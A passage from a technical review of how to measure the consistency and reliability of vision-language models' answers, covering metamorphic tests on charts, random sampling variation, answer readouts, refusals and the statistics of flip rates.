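After the adaptation, accuracy rose noticeably only on reworded questions, where the model was already right about two thirds of the time. One example shows how a model can become more consistent by losing a correct answer. The model was given four versions of a picture of a television studio. Before the adaptation, it described one as a studio with a camera and lights, and the other three as a living room or office. Afterwards, it described all four as a living room.

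The adapter that Chou and colleagues trained for MM-R3 had a similar effect on reworded questions. It raised LLaVA's consistency by about 10 points and its accuracy by 1.8.

### Does agreement add anything to confidence?

Running a model eight times is worthwhile only if the extra answers provide information that one run doesn't. Kalita and Singh tested this in October 2026 in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, using image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. They made six mild edits to each image, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur. Their consistency score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the classifier's confidence changed.

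On ordinary images, the score was worse at detecting errors than the probability of the top label, which takes only one run. The score's AUROC averaged 0.819 across 16 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.876 for the probability, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The share of edits that left the label unchanged had an AUROC of 0.700 when used alone.

Their explanation starts from the scores that a classifier gives to each label before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the top label leads by a margin *m*. For another label to overtake it, the edit has to change the two scores by at least *m* in total, so a flip requires

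*m* ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the vector of changes in all the scores. Flips therefore happen mostly when the margin is small, and the original output already shows the margin. Consistency would add information only if, at the same margin, edits moved the scores of wrong answers further than those of right ones. Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference, with an AUROC of 0.515.

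The inequality also makes it possible to predict stability without editing the new image. The effect of the edits on the scores was first measured on a set of unlabelled images, and a new image was accepted only if its margin exceeded nearly all of the measured changes. At one setting, 23% of images were accepted. Accepted images whose answers flipped made up only 0.02% of all images, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of accepted images, compared with 82.6% of the rest.

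Consistency was more useful when something had distorted the classifier's confidence. On images with added noise, it detected errors better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11. It also helped detect attacked images, which contain tiny changes designed to make the classifier confidently wrong. For the weakest attack, consistency separated attacked from normal images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the test could defeat it by also making the wrong label stable. However, at the strongest setting for stability, only 6% to 9% of attacks changed the label, down from nearly all.

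The chart results give more support to agreement as a predictor of correctness, probably in part because a new plotting library changes the picture more than a mild blur does. The confidence measures also differ, since a classifier's top probability refers directly to a label, whereas token probabilities in a written answer also depend on how the model words it. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence correlated at 0.76 with stability under image edits, but only at 0.28 with stability under rewordings. A single run may therefore have provided much of the information they got from image edits. For a closed model that doesn't report probabilities, agreement may be the only measure an evaluator can use.

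Neither signal is reliable when a model has learned a systematic error. Kalita and Singh tested classifiers on retinal scans. One model was right 63% of the time but kept its label under 91% of the edits. It recognised 12% of the scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as any others. Drusen appeared in 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. Adjusting the outputs of all the retinal models for this difference raised the average share of drusen cases they recognised from 14% to 53%, but this required knowing how common each condition was in the test set.

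## Edits whose effect on the answer can be calculated

Redrawing a chart can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every style, but changing the data behind the chart can. An equivariance test does this in four steps:

1. Draw the chart and ask the question.
2. Apply the edit's known effect to the model's own answer, which gives the answer that the model should give next (twice the first answer, if the edit doubles the data).
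3. Edit the data, redraw the chart in the same style and ask again.
4. Compare the second answer with the one from step 2.

None of these steps uses the correct answer, so the evaluator only has to know how the edit affects it. *Chartographer* instead calculates the correct answer for each edited chart and marks the model against that.

### A method from software testing

Software engineers call a rule like "double the data, double the answer" a metamorphic relation. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed using such rules to test programs whose correct output is hard to check. For example, if a program reports that the shortest route between two points in a large network has a length of 34, it is hard to confirm that no route is shorter. But if every link runs both ways, the program has a bug if it reports a different length for the shortest route back. It also has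 a bug if the shortest distances it reports from the start to a point on the route, and from that point to the end, don't add up to 34.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness, but a program that satisfies one may still be wrong.

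With text, such tests also produce many false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that the models failed 18% of the tests on average, but that only about 62% of the failures checked by hand were real. The rest were false alarms because, for example, the rewording had changed the meaning or two different answers were both acceptable. Tests on charts avoid much of this problem because a program changes the numbers, and the effect on the correct answer can be calculated.

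### Which errors escape an edit

In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, from August 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban work out which errors each edit can detect. Their theory covers systematic errors, which don't depend on the chart's style. Let *e* be the rule that turns the correct answer *a* into the model's answer, and let φ be the effect of the edit. The model first answers *e*(*a*), so its next answer should be φ(*e*(*a*)). The correct answer to the edited chart is φ(*a*), so the model actually answers *e*(φ(*a*)). The error escapes exactly when the two are equal:

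*e*(φ(*a*)) = φ(*e*(*a*)).

In other words, the result is the same whether the misreading or the edit comes first. Suppose a bar's true value is 50. One model reads every bar 10% too high, another reads every bar 5 units too high, and a third adds 10% and then 5 units.

| Misreading | Answer for 50 | After doubling the data | After adding 20 to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% high | 55 | Should say 110, says 110: escapes | Should say 75, says 77: caught |
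| 5 too high | 55 | Should say 110, says 105: caught | Should say 75, says 75: escapes |
| Both | 60 | Should say 120, says 115: caught | Should say 80, says 82: caught |

The first two models give the same wrong answer to the original chart, but each error goes undetected under a different edit. Doubling the data doesn't reveal a percentage error because the error doubles too, and a fixed error doesn't show up when the evaluator adds 20 because it stays the same.

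A purely cosmetic change doesn't alter the correct answer, so both sides of the equation are *e*(*a*). Cosmetic changes therefore can't reveal any systematic error, no matter how many styles the evaluator tries. Adding restyled charts to a set of data edits doesn't help detect these errors either.

*Relational Response Fields* (2026) proves a similar limit. Answers of 55 and 110 obey the doubling rule just as answers of 50 and 100 do, so a method that only measures how far answers break the rule can't distinguish the two pairs. Its estimate of the correct values must therefore have an expected error of at least half the distance between the pairs, either when the first pair is correct or when the second is.

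### Two edits catch every linear error

All three misreadings have the form *e*(*a*) = α*a* + β. If one edit multiplies the data by *c* and another adds δ, the gaps between the model's second answer and the required one are

*e*(*ca*) − *c* × *e*(*a*) = β(1 − *c*)

*e*(*a* + δ) − (*e*(*a*) + δ) = δ(α − 1).

If *c* isn't 1 and δ isn't 0, the first gap is zero only when β = 0 and the second only when α = 1. Only a model that reads the chart perfectly meets both conditions, so any model with a linear error fails at least one of the two edits. For example, a model that ignores the chart and always answers 40 (α = 0, β = 40) fails the doubling edit because its second answer should have been 80.

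If an error were exactly linear, one could calculate the true value from the two gaps. The third model's answer is 5 too low after doubling, so β is 5, and 2 too high after adding 20, so α is 1 + 2/20 = 1.1. Subtracting β from the original answer of 60 and dividing by α gives the true value, (60 − 5) / 1.1 = 50. Khanbayov and Kurban use the gaps only to detect errors, and real answers are probably too noisy to correct this way.

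The evaluator has to apply the two edits separately. Suppose a single edit doubles the data and then adds 20, and a model reads every value as 10% too high plus 2. It answers 57 for a bar of 50, so its expected answer after the edit is twice 57 plus 20, or 134. The edited bar is 120, which the model also reads as 134, so the test misses an error that either edit alone would have revealed.

The guarantee covers only linear errors, and models also make other kinds. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,119 questions about real scientific figures and found that the models often answered with the value of a labelled tick mark. When a bar reached 4.99 on an axis with labels up to 4, eight of the 16 models answered 4. Suppose a model always rounds to the nearest ten, so it reads a bar of 12 as 10. If the bar is doubled to 24, the model reads 20, and if 20 is added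 to the original bar instead, making 32, it reads 30. It passes both edits, although its first answer was 17% too low. With a bar of 14, the doubling edit would reveal the rounding, because the model would read 14 as 10 and 28 as 30, and 30 is not double its first answer.

*Chartography* (2026), a benchmark of professional charts, lists treating a nonlinear scale as linear among the likely causes of errors. On a logarithmic axis with labels at 100 and 1,000, the mark for 200 is 30% of the way up, so a model that makes this mistake reads it as 371. If the evaluator multiplies the data by ten, the model answers 3,710 and passes, because its answer also rises tenfold. If the evaluator doubles the data, the model answers 642 and fails, because double its first answer is 742. The size of an edit can therefore matter as much as its type in exposing an error.

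Algebra shows directly which edits to use when the possible errors are linear, but choosing edits is harder when the errors lack that structure. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) looks for the smallest set of metamorphic relations that detects every fault on a given list. It treats this as a version of set cover, which has no known fast exact method.

### Errors in labels

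An edit that swaps two labels can't detect a model that confuses those two labels. Suppose a chart shows sales of five products, and B sold the most. A model that confuses A with B answers A. The evaluator then swaps the labels A and B, so the tallest bar is now A, and the model answers B. Both answers are wrong, but the model passes the test because swapping the labels should change an answer of A to B.

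Cyclic relabelling moves every label along by one, so A becomes B, B becomes C, and the last label becomes A. The tallest bar, which was B, is now C, and the model reads it correctly. But the model's first answer was A, which should have changed to B after relabelling, so the mismatch reveals the error.

A model could match *m* labels one-to-one with their counterparts, correctly or incorrectly, in *m*! ways. Of these matchings, 2(*m* − 2)! would pass a test that swaps two labels, and *m* would pass a test that cycles all *m* labels. Both counts include the correct matching.

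| Labels | Possible matchings | Escape a swap | Escape a cyclic relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 | 720 | 48 | 6 |

The cyclic edit is better than the swap at catching label errors when a chart has five or more labels. Khanbayov and Kurban compared the two edits on 150 label errors from charts with six labels. The cyclic edit caught 66 (44.0%) and the swap caught 8 (5.3%). The cyclic edit caught 60 errors that the swap missed, and the swap caught two that the cyclic edit missed.

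They say this eightfold improvement matches the theory, since 48 is eight times 6. But 48 and 6 are the numbers of label errors that escape a swap and a cyclic relabelling. If all label errors were equally likely, a swap would catch 93% of them and a cyclic relabelling 99%, so the eightfold match looks like a coincidence. Real label errors are clearly much harder to catch than random ones. Some may come from models that pick the wrong bar and then read its label correctly. When the labels move, the answer moves with them, so no relabelling can reveal this mistake.

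### The score and the test set

Khanbayov and Kurban turn these checks into the Equivariance-Consistency Score (ECS):

ECS = (edits after which the model gives the required answer) / (number of edits).

Labels must match exactly, and numbers may differ by up to 5%. An answer counts as unreliable if its score is below a threshold, normally 0.5.

The 5% tolerance lets all three misreadings of the bar of 50 pass both edits, since the largest gap in the worked example is 5 out of 110, or 4.5%. On that bar, a fixed error fails the doubling edit only if it is larger than about 5.6, and a percentage error fails the adding edit only if it is larger than 20%. Larger edits can expose smaller errors. If the evaluator adds 100 instead of 20, the model that reads 10% high answers 165 instead of the 155 expected from its first answer, and the 6.5% gap exceeds the tolerance.

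Their test set, REND-EQUIV, has six types of chart. Each question comes with eight restyled versions of its chart and up to three edited ones. There are five kinds of edit:

- multiply a data series by a constant
- add a constant to it
- delete the largest item
- swap two labels
- change the range of the axis, which leaves the answer the same and serves as a control

Khanbayov and Kurban ran the tests on the same three models as in their restyling study: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B. They note in that study that the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may make a different mix of errors.

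### How many stable errors the edits caught

The theory matters most for wrong answers that survive restyling. Khanbayov and Kurban count an answer as stable if the agreement across the eight styles is at least 75%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 97 stable wrong answers to 900 questions. They predicted how the edits would rank before measuring how many of these errors each one caught:

| Edit | Prediction | Stable errors caught |
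|---|---|---|
| Multiply | High | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Add | High | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| Delete the largest | Partial | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Swap two labels | Almost none | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Change the axis range | None | 13 of 97 (13%) |

The two numerical edits did far better than the swap and the control for all three models. The difference between multiplying and adding was too small to distinguish from chance.

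If every error were systematic, the control would have caught nothing. Its 13% roughly measures how often an answer changes for other reasons, and on this model deleting or swapping did little or no better than the control. The swap was more useful on the other models, catching 28.8% of stable errors on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 52.5% on InternVL2-8B. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that InternVL2-8B more often mixes up labels on charts with several series.

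No edit is best for every kind of error. The paper cites an older study of classifiers in which relabelling detected the most faults and rescaling detected some of the fewest, the reverse of the order here. Rescaling can miss a fault that mixes up categories, and relabelling can miss a misread number.

The full score caught 53.6% of the stable errors while also flagging 14% of the correct answers (the false alarm rate). Flagging answers at random at that rate would catch 14% of the stable errors. At the same false alarm rate, the probability of the answer's tokens caught 25.8%. Agreement across repeated samples caught 23.1%, though this was measured on only 39 errors. Agreement across styles caught none, because the errors were selected for having high agreement. Over all 900 questions, ECS had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.788 for agreement across styles and 0.906 for the two combined.

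ECS caught all 37 stable errors on pie charts but only 14 of the 60 on other charts (23%), including 1 of the 30 on grouped bar charts. Pie charts may be a special case because they show shares. If no values are printed on a pie chart, doubling all the data leaves the picture the same. A model that answers a question about an amount with a percentage would then repeat its answer and automatically fail the test. Nearly all the wrong answers about pie charts were stable, which could also mean that the model couldn't answer a whole category of questions.

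The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Khanbayov and Kurban report a rate of 14% at a threshold of 0.5, but in their appendix they report 4.0% at that threshold for two of the three batches of 300 questions. The third batch would need a rate of about 34% to bring the average to 14%, so one of the figures may belong to a different threshold.

Counting the control as one of the edits also makes systematic errors harder to detect. A systematic error always passes the control, so if it also passes one of two other edits, it scores 2/3 and isn't flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The test can therefore miss pure percentage errors and pure fixed errors, which the two numerical edits should together catch. Raising the threshold to 0.70 increased detection on those two batches from 50% to 69%, but also raised false alarms from 4.0% to 13.8%.

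### A check that doesn't depend on stability

Errors that survive restyling are also likely to survive a change of axis range, so the low rate for the control is partly a result of selecting such errors. To avoid this, Khanbayov and Kurban labelled 200 wrong answers from the three models by hand, whether or not they were stable. They classified 151 as linear errors and 49 as label errors. The edits caught 92.1% of the linear errors and 29.8% of the label errors, which again fits the predicted order.

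This check provides less evidence about whether real errors are linear. Any single wrong number fits some linear rule. For example, a model that reads 50 as 60 could be reading every value 20% too high or 10 units too high. Unless the labels were also based on the answers to the edited charts, they mainly separate wrong numbers from wrong labels. Unstable errors are also easier to catch, because an answer that varies for any reason is unlikely to change by exactly the required amount.

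### Charts without their data

An evaluator can edit a chart only if the underlying data are available. For a published chart, this means recovering the numbers from the image first. Khanbayov and Kurban tried this on 300 questions from ChartQA, a benchmark of real charts. They set aside 70 questions that didn't have numerical answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted a data table for 218 of the other 230. They then drew each table twice, the second time with every value doubled, and tested two other models:

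| Model | Accuracy | Second answer not double the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7% | 22.0% |

GPT-4o answered 38.7% of the questions incorrectly and failed the doubling test on even more. At least 8.8% of the questions must have been ones it answered correctly but still failed the test on, so the test flagged at least one in seven of its correct answers. Some questions ask for a count, which shouldn't double, but Khanbayov and Kurban found only six such cases among the 436 answers. Questions about ratios would have the same problem.

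Mistakes in the extracted table don't invalidate the test. If Gemini reads a 40 as 45, the evaluator draws the two new charts with 45 and 90, and the answer should still double. But the model is then tested on redrawn charts, which may lack the crowded layout or unusual axis that made the original hard to read. Recovering the original data exactly is still difficult. The best model in PlotGround, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of questions and within 2% on 73.8%.

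An evaluator who has the data behind a chart can often calculate the correct answer. Equivariance tests save the work of writing a program for every question, but someone still has to know how the edit affects each correct answer. A user who has the data may not need the chart. When Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent the source tables instead of the figures, its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.4% and the cost fell by 72%.

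### When the edited chart is harder or easier to read

The theory assumes that the model makes the same error on both charts, but the errors may differ if one chart is harder to read. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on simple bar charts, and it read 97.6% of the original values correctly. It was right on both the original and the edited chart in about 95% of pairs when they changed a bar's height or swapped labels, but in only 72% when they changed the axis scale.

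Doubling the values in a chart can have much the same effect as changing its scale. If the plotting program adjusts the axis to fit, the bars may look the same, with only the numbers beside them changed. A model that read the first chart correctly could fail on the second because it is harder to read.

In REND-EQUIV, accuracy after the data were multiplied was within 2.3 points of accuracy on the original charts, so any change in difficulty probably had little effect on that test. But accuracy was 3.8 to 8.4 points higher after a constant was added, and 6.9 to 12.5 points higher after the largest item was deleted. If a model misreads the original and then reads an easier version correctly, its two answers usually break the rule. Some of the 48 errors caught by adding a constant may therefore reflect an easier chart rather than the kind of error the theory describes.

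### What a passing score leaves open

A failed edit shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. An answer can also pass every edit and still be wrong, and Khanbayov and Kurban warn against presenting a high score as a guarantee. Of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 97 stable wrong answers, 28 passed every edit, so no threshold could have flagged them.

The model gave 623 stable answers, of which 16% were wrong. ECS caught 52 of these errors at the 14% false alarm rate. Removing them would leave 45 wrong answers among at most 571, so at least 8% of the answers that passed both the restyling and the data edits would still be wrong.

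## Random variation, answer extraction and sample size

Some flips would occur even without a perturbation, because language models normally pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, two answers to the same question will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

With more than two possible answers, two runs both give answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ², so

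repeat disagreement = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ².

The formula applies to each question separately. If a model always answers "yes" to 80% of the questions and picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability on the rest, 90% of its answers are "yes", but two runs on the same question disagree only 10% of the time on average.

Evaluators can estimate how often two runs disagree without knowing the probability of each answer. They ask each question several times and count the pairs of answers that differ. If a model answers "yes" four times and "no" once, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the estimate for that question is 40%. Two runs per question are enough if there are many questions.

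The next step is to subtract this baseline from the flip rate, but a perturbation can also make a model more or less certain. Suppose a model says "yes" 60% of the time to the original question and always says "yes" to the reworded one. The two versions disagree 40% of the time, which is less than the 48% for two runs of the original. Subtracting 48% would suggest that the rewording had a negative effect. The evaluator should repeat both versions and subtract the average of their baselines (48% and 0% here). For a yes-or-no question, this gives

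excess = flip rate − average repeat disagreement = (*p* − *p*′)²,

where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities of "yes" for the two versions. The excess is 16 points in this example, and it is zero only if the perturbation leaves the probability unchanged.

On its PSF-Med leaderboard, saillab repeated the original questions for one model, GPT-5-mini. The table shows how often its answer changed.

| X-rays | Same input again | Reworded question | Another patient's X-ray |
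|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% |
| Spanish | 2.0% | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| Vietnamese | 3.0% | 5.1% | 7.2% |

Random variation alone could explain most of GPT-5-mini's flips on reworded questions, and nearly all of them on the Spanish X-rays. The effect of changing the X-ray is much larger than the baseline, except on the Vietnamese set. saillab repeated only the original wording, and only once, so the excess over the baseline is a rough estimate. The other models on the leaderboard have no baseline, so it's unclear how much of the difference between them is random.

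An effect larger than random variation may not be enough to show that a particular kind of change matters. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests perturbations of medical cases, such as uncertain or colourful language, against repeated runs and then against harmless paraphrases. Some effects exceeded the random variation but were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The comparison with repeated runs uses a permutation test. If the perturbation has no effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" are interchangeable, so the evaluator shuffles them many times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

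### Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical. They nearly are when evaluators run a model on their own hardware. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues ran one of their MedGemma-27B tests twice and got 45 flips out of 3,199 the first time and 44 the second.

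Hosted models are less repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round their results, so the order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

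*GYROval* (2026) reports that a lab got 80 different replies from 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero. When the lab switched to software whose arithmetic didn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Replies with different text can still give the same answer. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), 50 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero produced between 3 and 10 different code files, depending on the prompt, but that count includes purely cosmetic differences.

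Some newer models don't offer temperature zero. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that OpenAI rejects the setting for its reasoning models, but OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, accepts the same request and returns a normal answer. An evaluator could therefore report a temperature of zero that had no effect.

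Even where temperature zero removes random variation, it can misrepresent how sensitive a model is to rewording. If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the answer at temperature zero stays the same, but a drop from 51% to 49% flips it every time. The first change would affect people who use the model at its normal temperature far more.

### Being right every time

Some benchmarks repeat each question and require every answer to be correct. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues do this for 136 families of four similar prompts. If *c* of a model's six answers to a prompt are right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is

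(ways to choose four of the *c* right answers) / (15 ways to choose four of six).

This is 100% for six right answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for fewer. The score for a family is the product over its four prompts, so a single wrong answer among the 24 cuts it to 33%. The averages for the five best models show the effect of each requirement:

| What must be right | Average score |
|---|---|
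| One answer | 96.9% |
| Four answers to the same prompt | 95.5% |
| Four answers to each of the four prompts | 85.8% |

Repeating the same prompt lowers these models' scores by only 1.4 points. If every answer had an independent 3.1% chance of being wrong, all sixteen would be right only 60% of the time, so most errors must come from prompts that a model repeatedly gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from prompts with mixed results.

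The 85.8% therefore measures neither random variation nor invariance. The variants keep the logic of the task but may differ in their correct answers and difficulty. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Images made consistent success harder. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) isolates random variation better because nothing changes between runs. It has 161 questions about scientific images, such as what a protein in a laboratory gel weighs. Models can enlarge the images and run code. Each model answers every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right.

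Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once in three runs, but Kimi solved 45% all three times and Astra 63%. Kimi therefore had mixed results on roughly 30% of the tasks and Astra on 12%. For each of these tasks, two of the three possible pairs of runs contain one right and one wrong answer, so about 20% of all Kimi's pairs and 8% of Astra's differed in this way. These rates are as high as many of the flip rates that evaluators attribute to rewording.

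### How the evaluator reads the answer

A *readout* is the rule that turns a model's output into the answer that the evaluator compares. In ModaLens, the study of X-ray swaps with and without a report, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues compared three readouts:

- The lowercase first-token readout compares the probabilities that the reply begins with "yes" or "no" in lower case.
- The token-family readout first adds up the probabilities of all the spellings of each word, including "Yes" and "No".
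- The generated-answer readout lets the model write a reply and looks for a yes or no in it.

They used each one with and without the instruction "Answer with exactly Yes or No." These are the flip rates for MedGemma-27B when they asked one question per X-ray:

| Instruction | Readout | With report | Without report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lowercase first token | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| Yes | Token family | 0.8% | 17.7% |
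| Yes | Generated answer | 0.8% | 17.7% |
| No | Lowercase first token | 1.4% | 10.3% |
| No | Token family | 1.1% | 17.4% |
| No | Generated answer | 1.8% | 11.6% |

With the instruction, the readouts nearly agree. Without it, the flip rate in the last column is 10.3% or 17.4%, depending on whether the evaluator counts capitalized answers. The model nearly always begins with a capital, and the lowercase words had an average probability below 0.01%, so the first readout compares two replies that the model would almost never give. In the generated answers, the model would begin "Based on the provided report" instead of giving a plain "no", and would reach the researchers' eight-token limit before answering.

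Two readouts can also have similar flip rates but differ on which answers flip. With the instruction and without the report, the first and third readouts gave nearly the same flip rate but disagreed on 7% to 9% of the answers.

The order of the image and text in the prompt also had a large effect. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues normally put the image first. When they put the text first in the main test of 14 questions per X-ray, the flip rate with the report barely changed (4.7% to 4.9%), but the rate without it fell from 17.1% to 12.8%. This reduced the measured effect of the report from 12.4 points to 7.8. For individual findings, the rate without the report changed by anywhere from a fall of 21.7 points to a rise of 14.3. Changing the instruction to "No or Yes" had much less effect, altering between 0.6% and 1.8% of the answers.

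### Refusals and unreadable answers

Suppose that, of 100 pairs of answers, five are flips and another ten have one unreadable reply. Dropping the unreadable pairs gives a flip rate of 5 out of 90, or 5.6%, while counting them as flips gives 15%. Neither choice is always right, but reporting both rates shows how much the result depends on that choice.

How missing answers are handled matters a great deal for Kimi K3, which often ran out of tokens before answering. saillab dropped the model's unreadable replies on the Boston X-rays, leaving 1,634 of 1,904 pairs and a flip rate of 6.9%. If none of the missing pairs were flips, the rate would be 5.9%, and if all of them were, it would be 20.1%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had rates between 7.9% and 9.3% on the same questions, so the data can't show whether Kimi K3 was more consistent. The missing answers are unlikely to be a random sample,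 because a model tends to run out of tokens on the questions it reasons about longest.

A refusal can also be the right answer. With thinking on, Claude Opus 5 declined to answer 22 of the 500 Boston questions when saillab removed the X-ray. Its answer changed on 27.6% of the other 478 questions. Counting the refusals as changes raises the rate to 30.8% of all 500, which seems more sensible here because the model did react to the missing image.

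Refusals are harder to justify when the question is harmless and complete. Kelly and colleagues count such refusals as failures, along with empty replies. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time, but counting those refusals as correct would raise its score for getting all sixteen answers right from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### Confidence intervals

Suppose ten patients each supply 100 questions. One patient's X-rays are so faint that the model flips on half of that patient's questions, and it flips on none of the others. The overall flip rate is 5%. Treating the 1,000 questions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6%. But another ten patients might include none with faint X-rays, which would make the rate 0%, or three, which would make it 15%.

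A clustered bootstrap accounts for this. The evaluator draws ten patients at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and includes all the questions for each patient drawn. The evaluator then calculates the flip rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the flip rates.

In ModaLens, 293 patients supplied 44,786 trials. The flip rate without the report was 20.9%. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues resampled patients and got an interval of 19.7% to 22.1%, about three times as wide as the 20.6% to 21.3% they would have got by treating the trials as independent. The trials therefore estimate the flip rate about as precisely as 4,300 independent trials would.

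Questions can share a patient, a source image or their wording. saillab's 500 Spanish questions have only 47 different wordings. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer with and without the X-ray on 81.8% of the questions. The interval around that figure is 78% to 85% if the evaluator counts each question separately, and 55% to 91% if the evaluator resamples wordings. The evaluator should resample whichever unit the results depend on most, and may need to try more than one.

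### Comparing two models or two conditions

McNemar's test is a paired test that compares how consistent two models are on the same questions. It uses only the questions on which one model changes its answer and the other doesn't. If the models are equally consistent, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one.

In their study of fine-tuning, Sadanandan and Behzadan reduced MedGemma-4B's flips from 23 to 7 on the same 158 questions. They compared the two rates with a test that assumes separate sets of questions. The paired result depends on how the flips overlap:

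| Overlap | Flipped only before | Flipped only after | Paired *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7 were among the 23 | 16 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| None were | 23 | 7 | 0.005 |

The improvement would be hard to explain by chance in either case, but when results are closer, the conclusion could depend on the overlap, so evaluators should publish the overlap.

A paired test can also compare a perturbation with a repeated run. On 26 questions about the Vietnamese X-rays, GPT-5-mini kept its answer when given the same X-ray again but changed it when given another patient's. The reverse happened on five questions. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.0002, but the 500 questions have only 11 different wordings, and when saillab allowed for this, the *p*-value rose to 0.07.

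### Cohen's kappa

Agreement is easy to achieve for a model that nearly always gives one answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the measured agreement and *E* is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated but each kept its share of "yes" answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.

When GPT-5-mini answered the questions twice, its answers agreed on 97.0% of the Vietnamese questions and 92.5% of the Boston questions. But it said "yes" to only about 4% of the Vietnamese questions, so chance alone would give 92.5% agreement there, compared with 51.2% on the Boston questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.60 for the Vietnamese questions and 0.85 for the Boston ones, so by this measure the model was more consistent on the Boston questions. The model first answered "yes" to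 21 Vietnamese questions and repeated that answer on only 12 of them.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found a similar pattern for support devices when they swapped the X-ray. Answers agreed 94.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.37. Kappa is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer, because *A* and *E* are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. It also depends on how common each answer is, so evaluators should report it alongside the flip rate and the share of "yes" answers.

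### How many questions are enough

To separate flip rates of *p* and *q* with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

independent comparisons per model. For rates of 5% and 8%, *n* is about 1,060.

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of comparisons needed if their answers tend to flip together. If half of the first model's flips are also flips for the second, about 690 comparisons are enough. But the average correlation between models' flips in PSF-Med was only 0.07, and at that level about 980 are still needed.

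Several paraphrases of one question provide less information than the same number of separate questions. For GPT-5-mini on the Boston X-rays, the interval was about 1.5 times as wide when saillab resampled questions instead of pairs, so the evaluator needs about 2.2 times as many comparisons, or 2,300. That is about 600 questions with just under four paraphrases each, so saillab's 500 questions per dataset are slightly too few to separate 5% from 8% reliably on one dataset. Measuring the excess over the repeat baseline takes even more data, because the baseline has its own sampling error.

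### What a published flip rate should state

- The perturbation, and whether the correct answer should stay the same or change.
- Whether the rate counts pairs or questions, and the number of variants per question. An any-variant rate rises with that number, as Sadanandan and Behzadan showed.
- The exact model version, its temperature and reasoning settings, and whether the provider actually applies them.
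- How often answers change when the input stays the same.
- The full prompt, including the order of image and text and any instruction about the form of the answer.
- The readout.
- The number of refusals and unreadable answers, and the flip rate with and without them.
- The share of each answer, such as "yes", before and after the perturbation.
- The number of patients, images and distinct question wordings, and which of these the evaluator resampled for the confidence interval.
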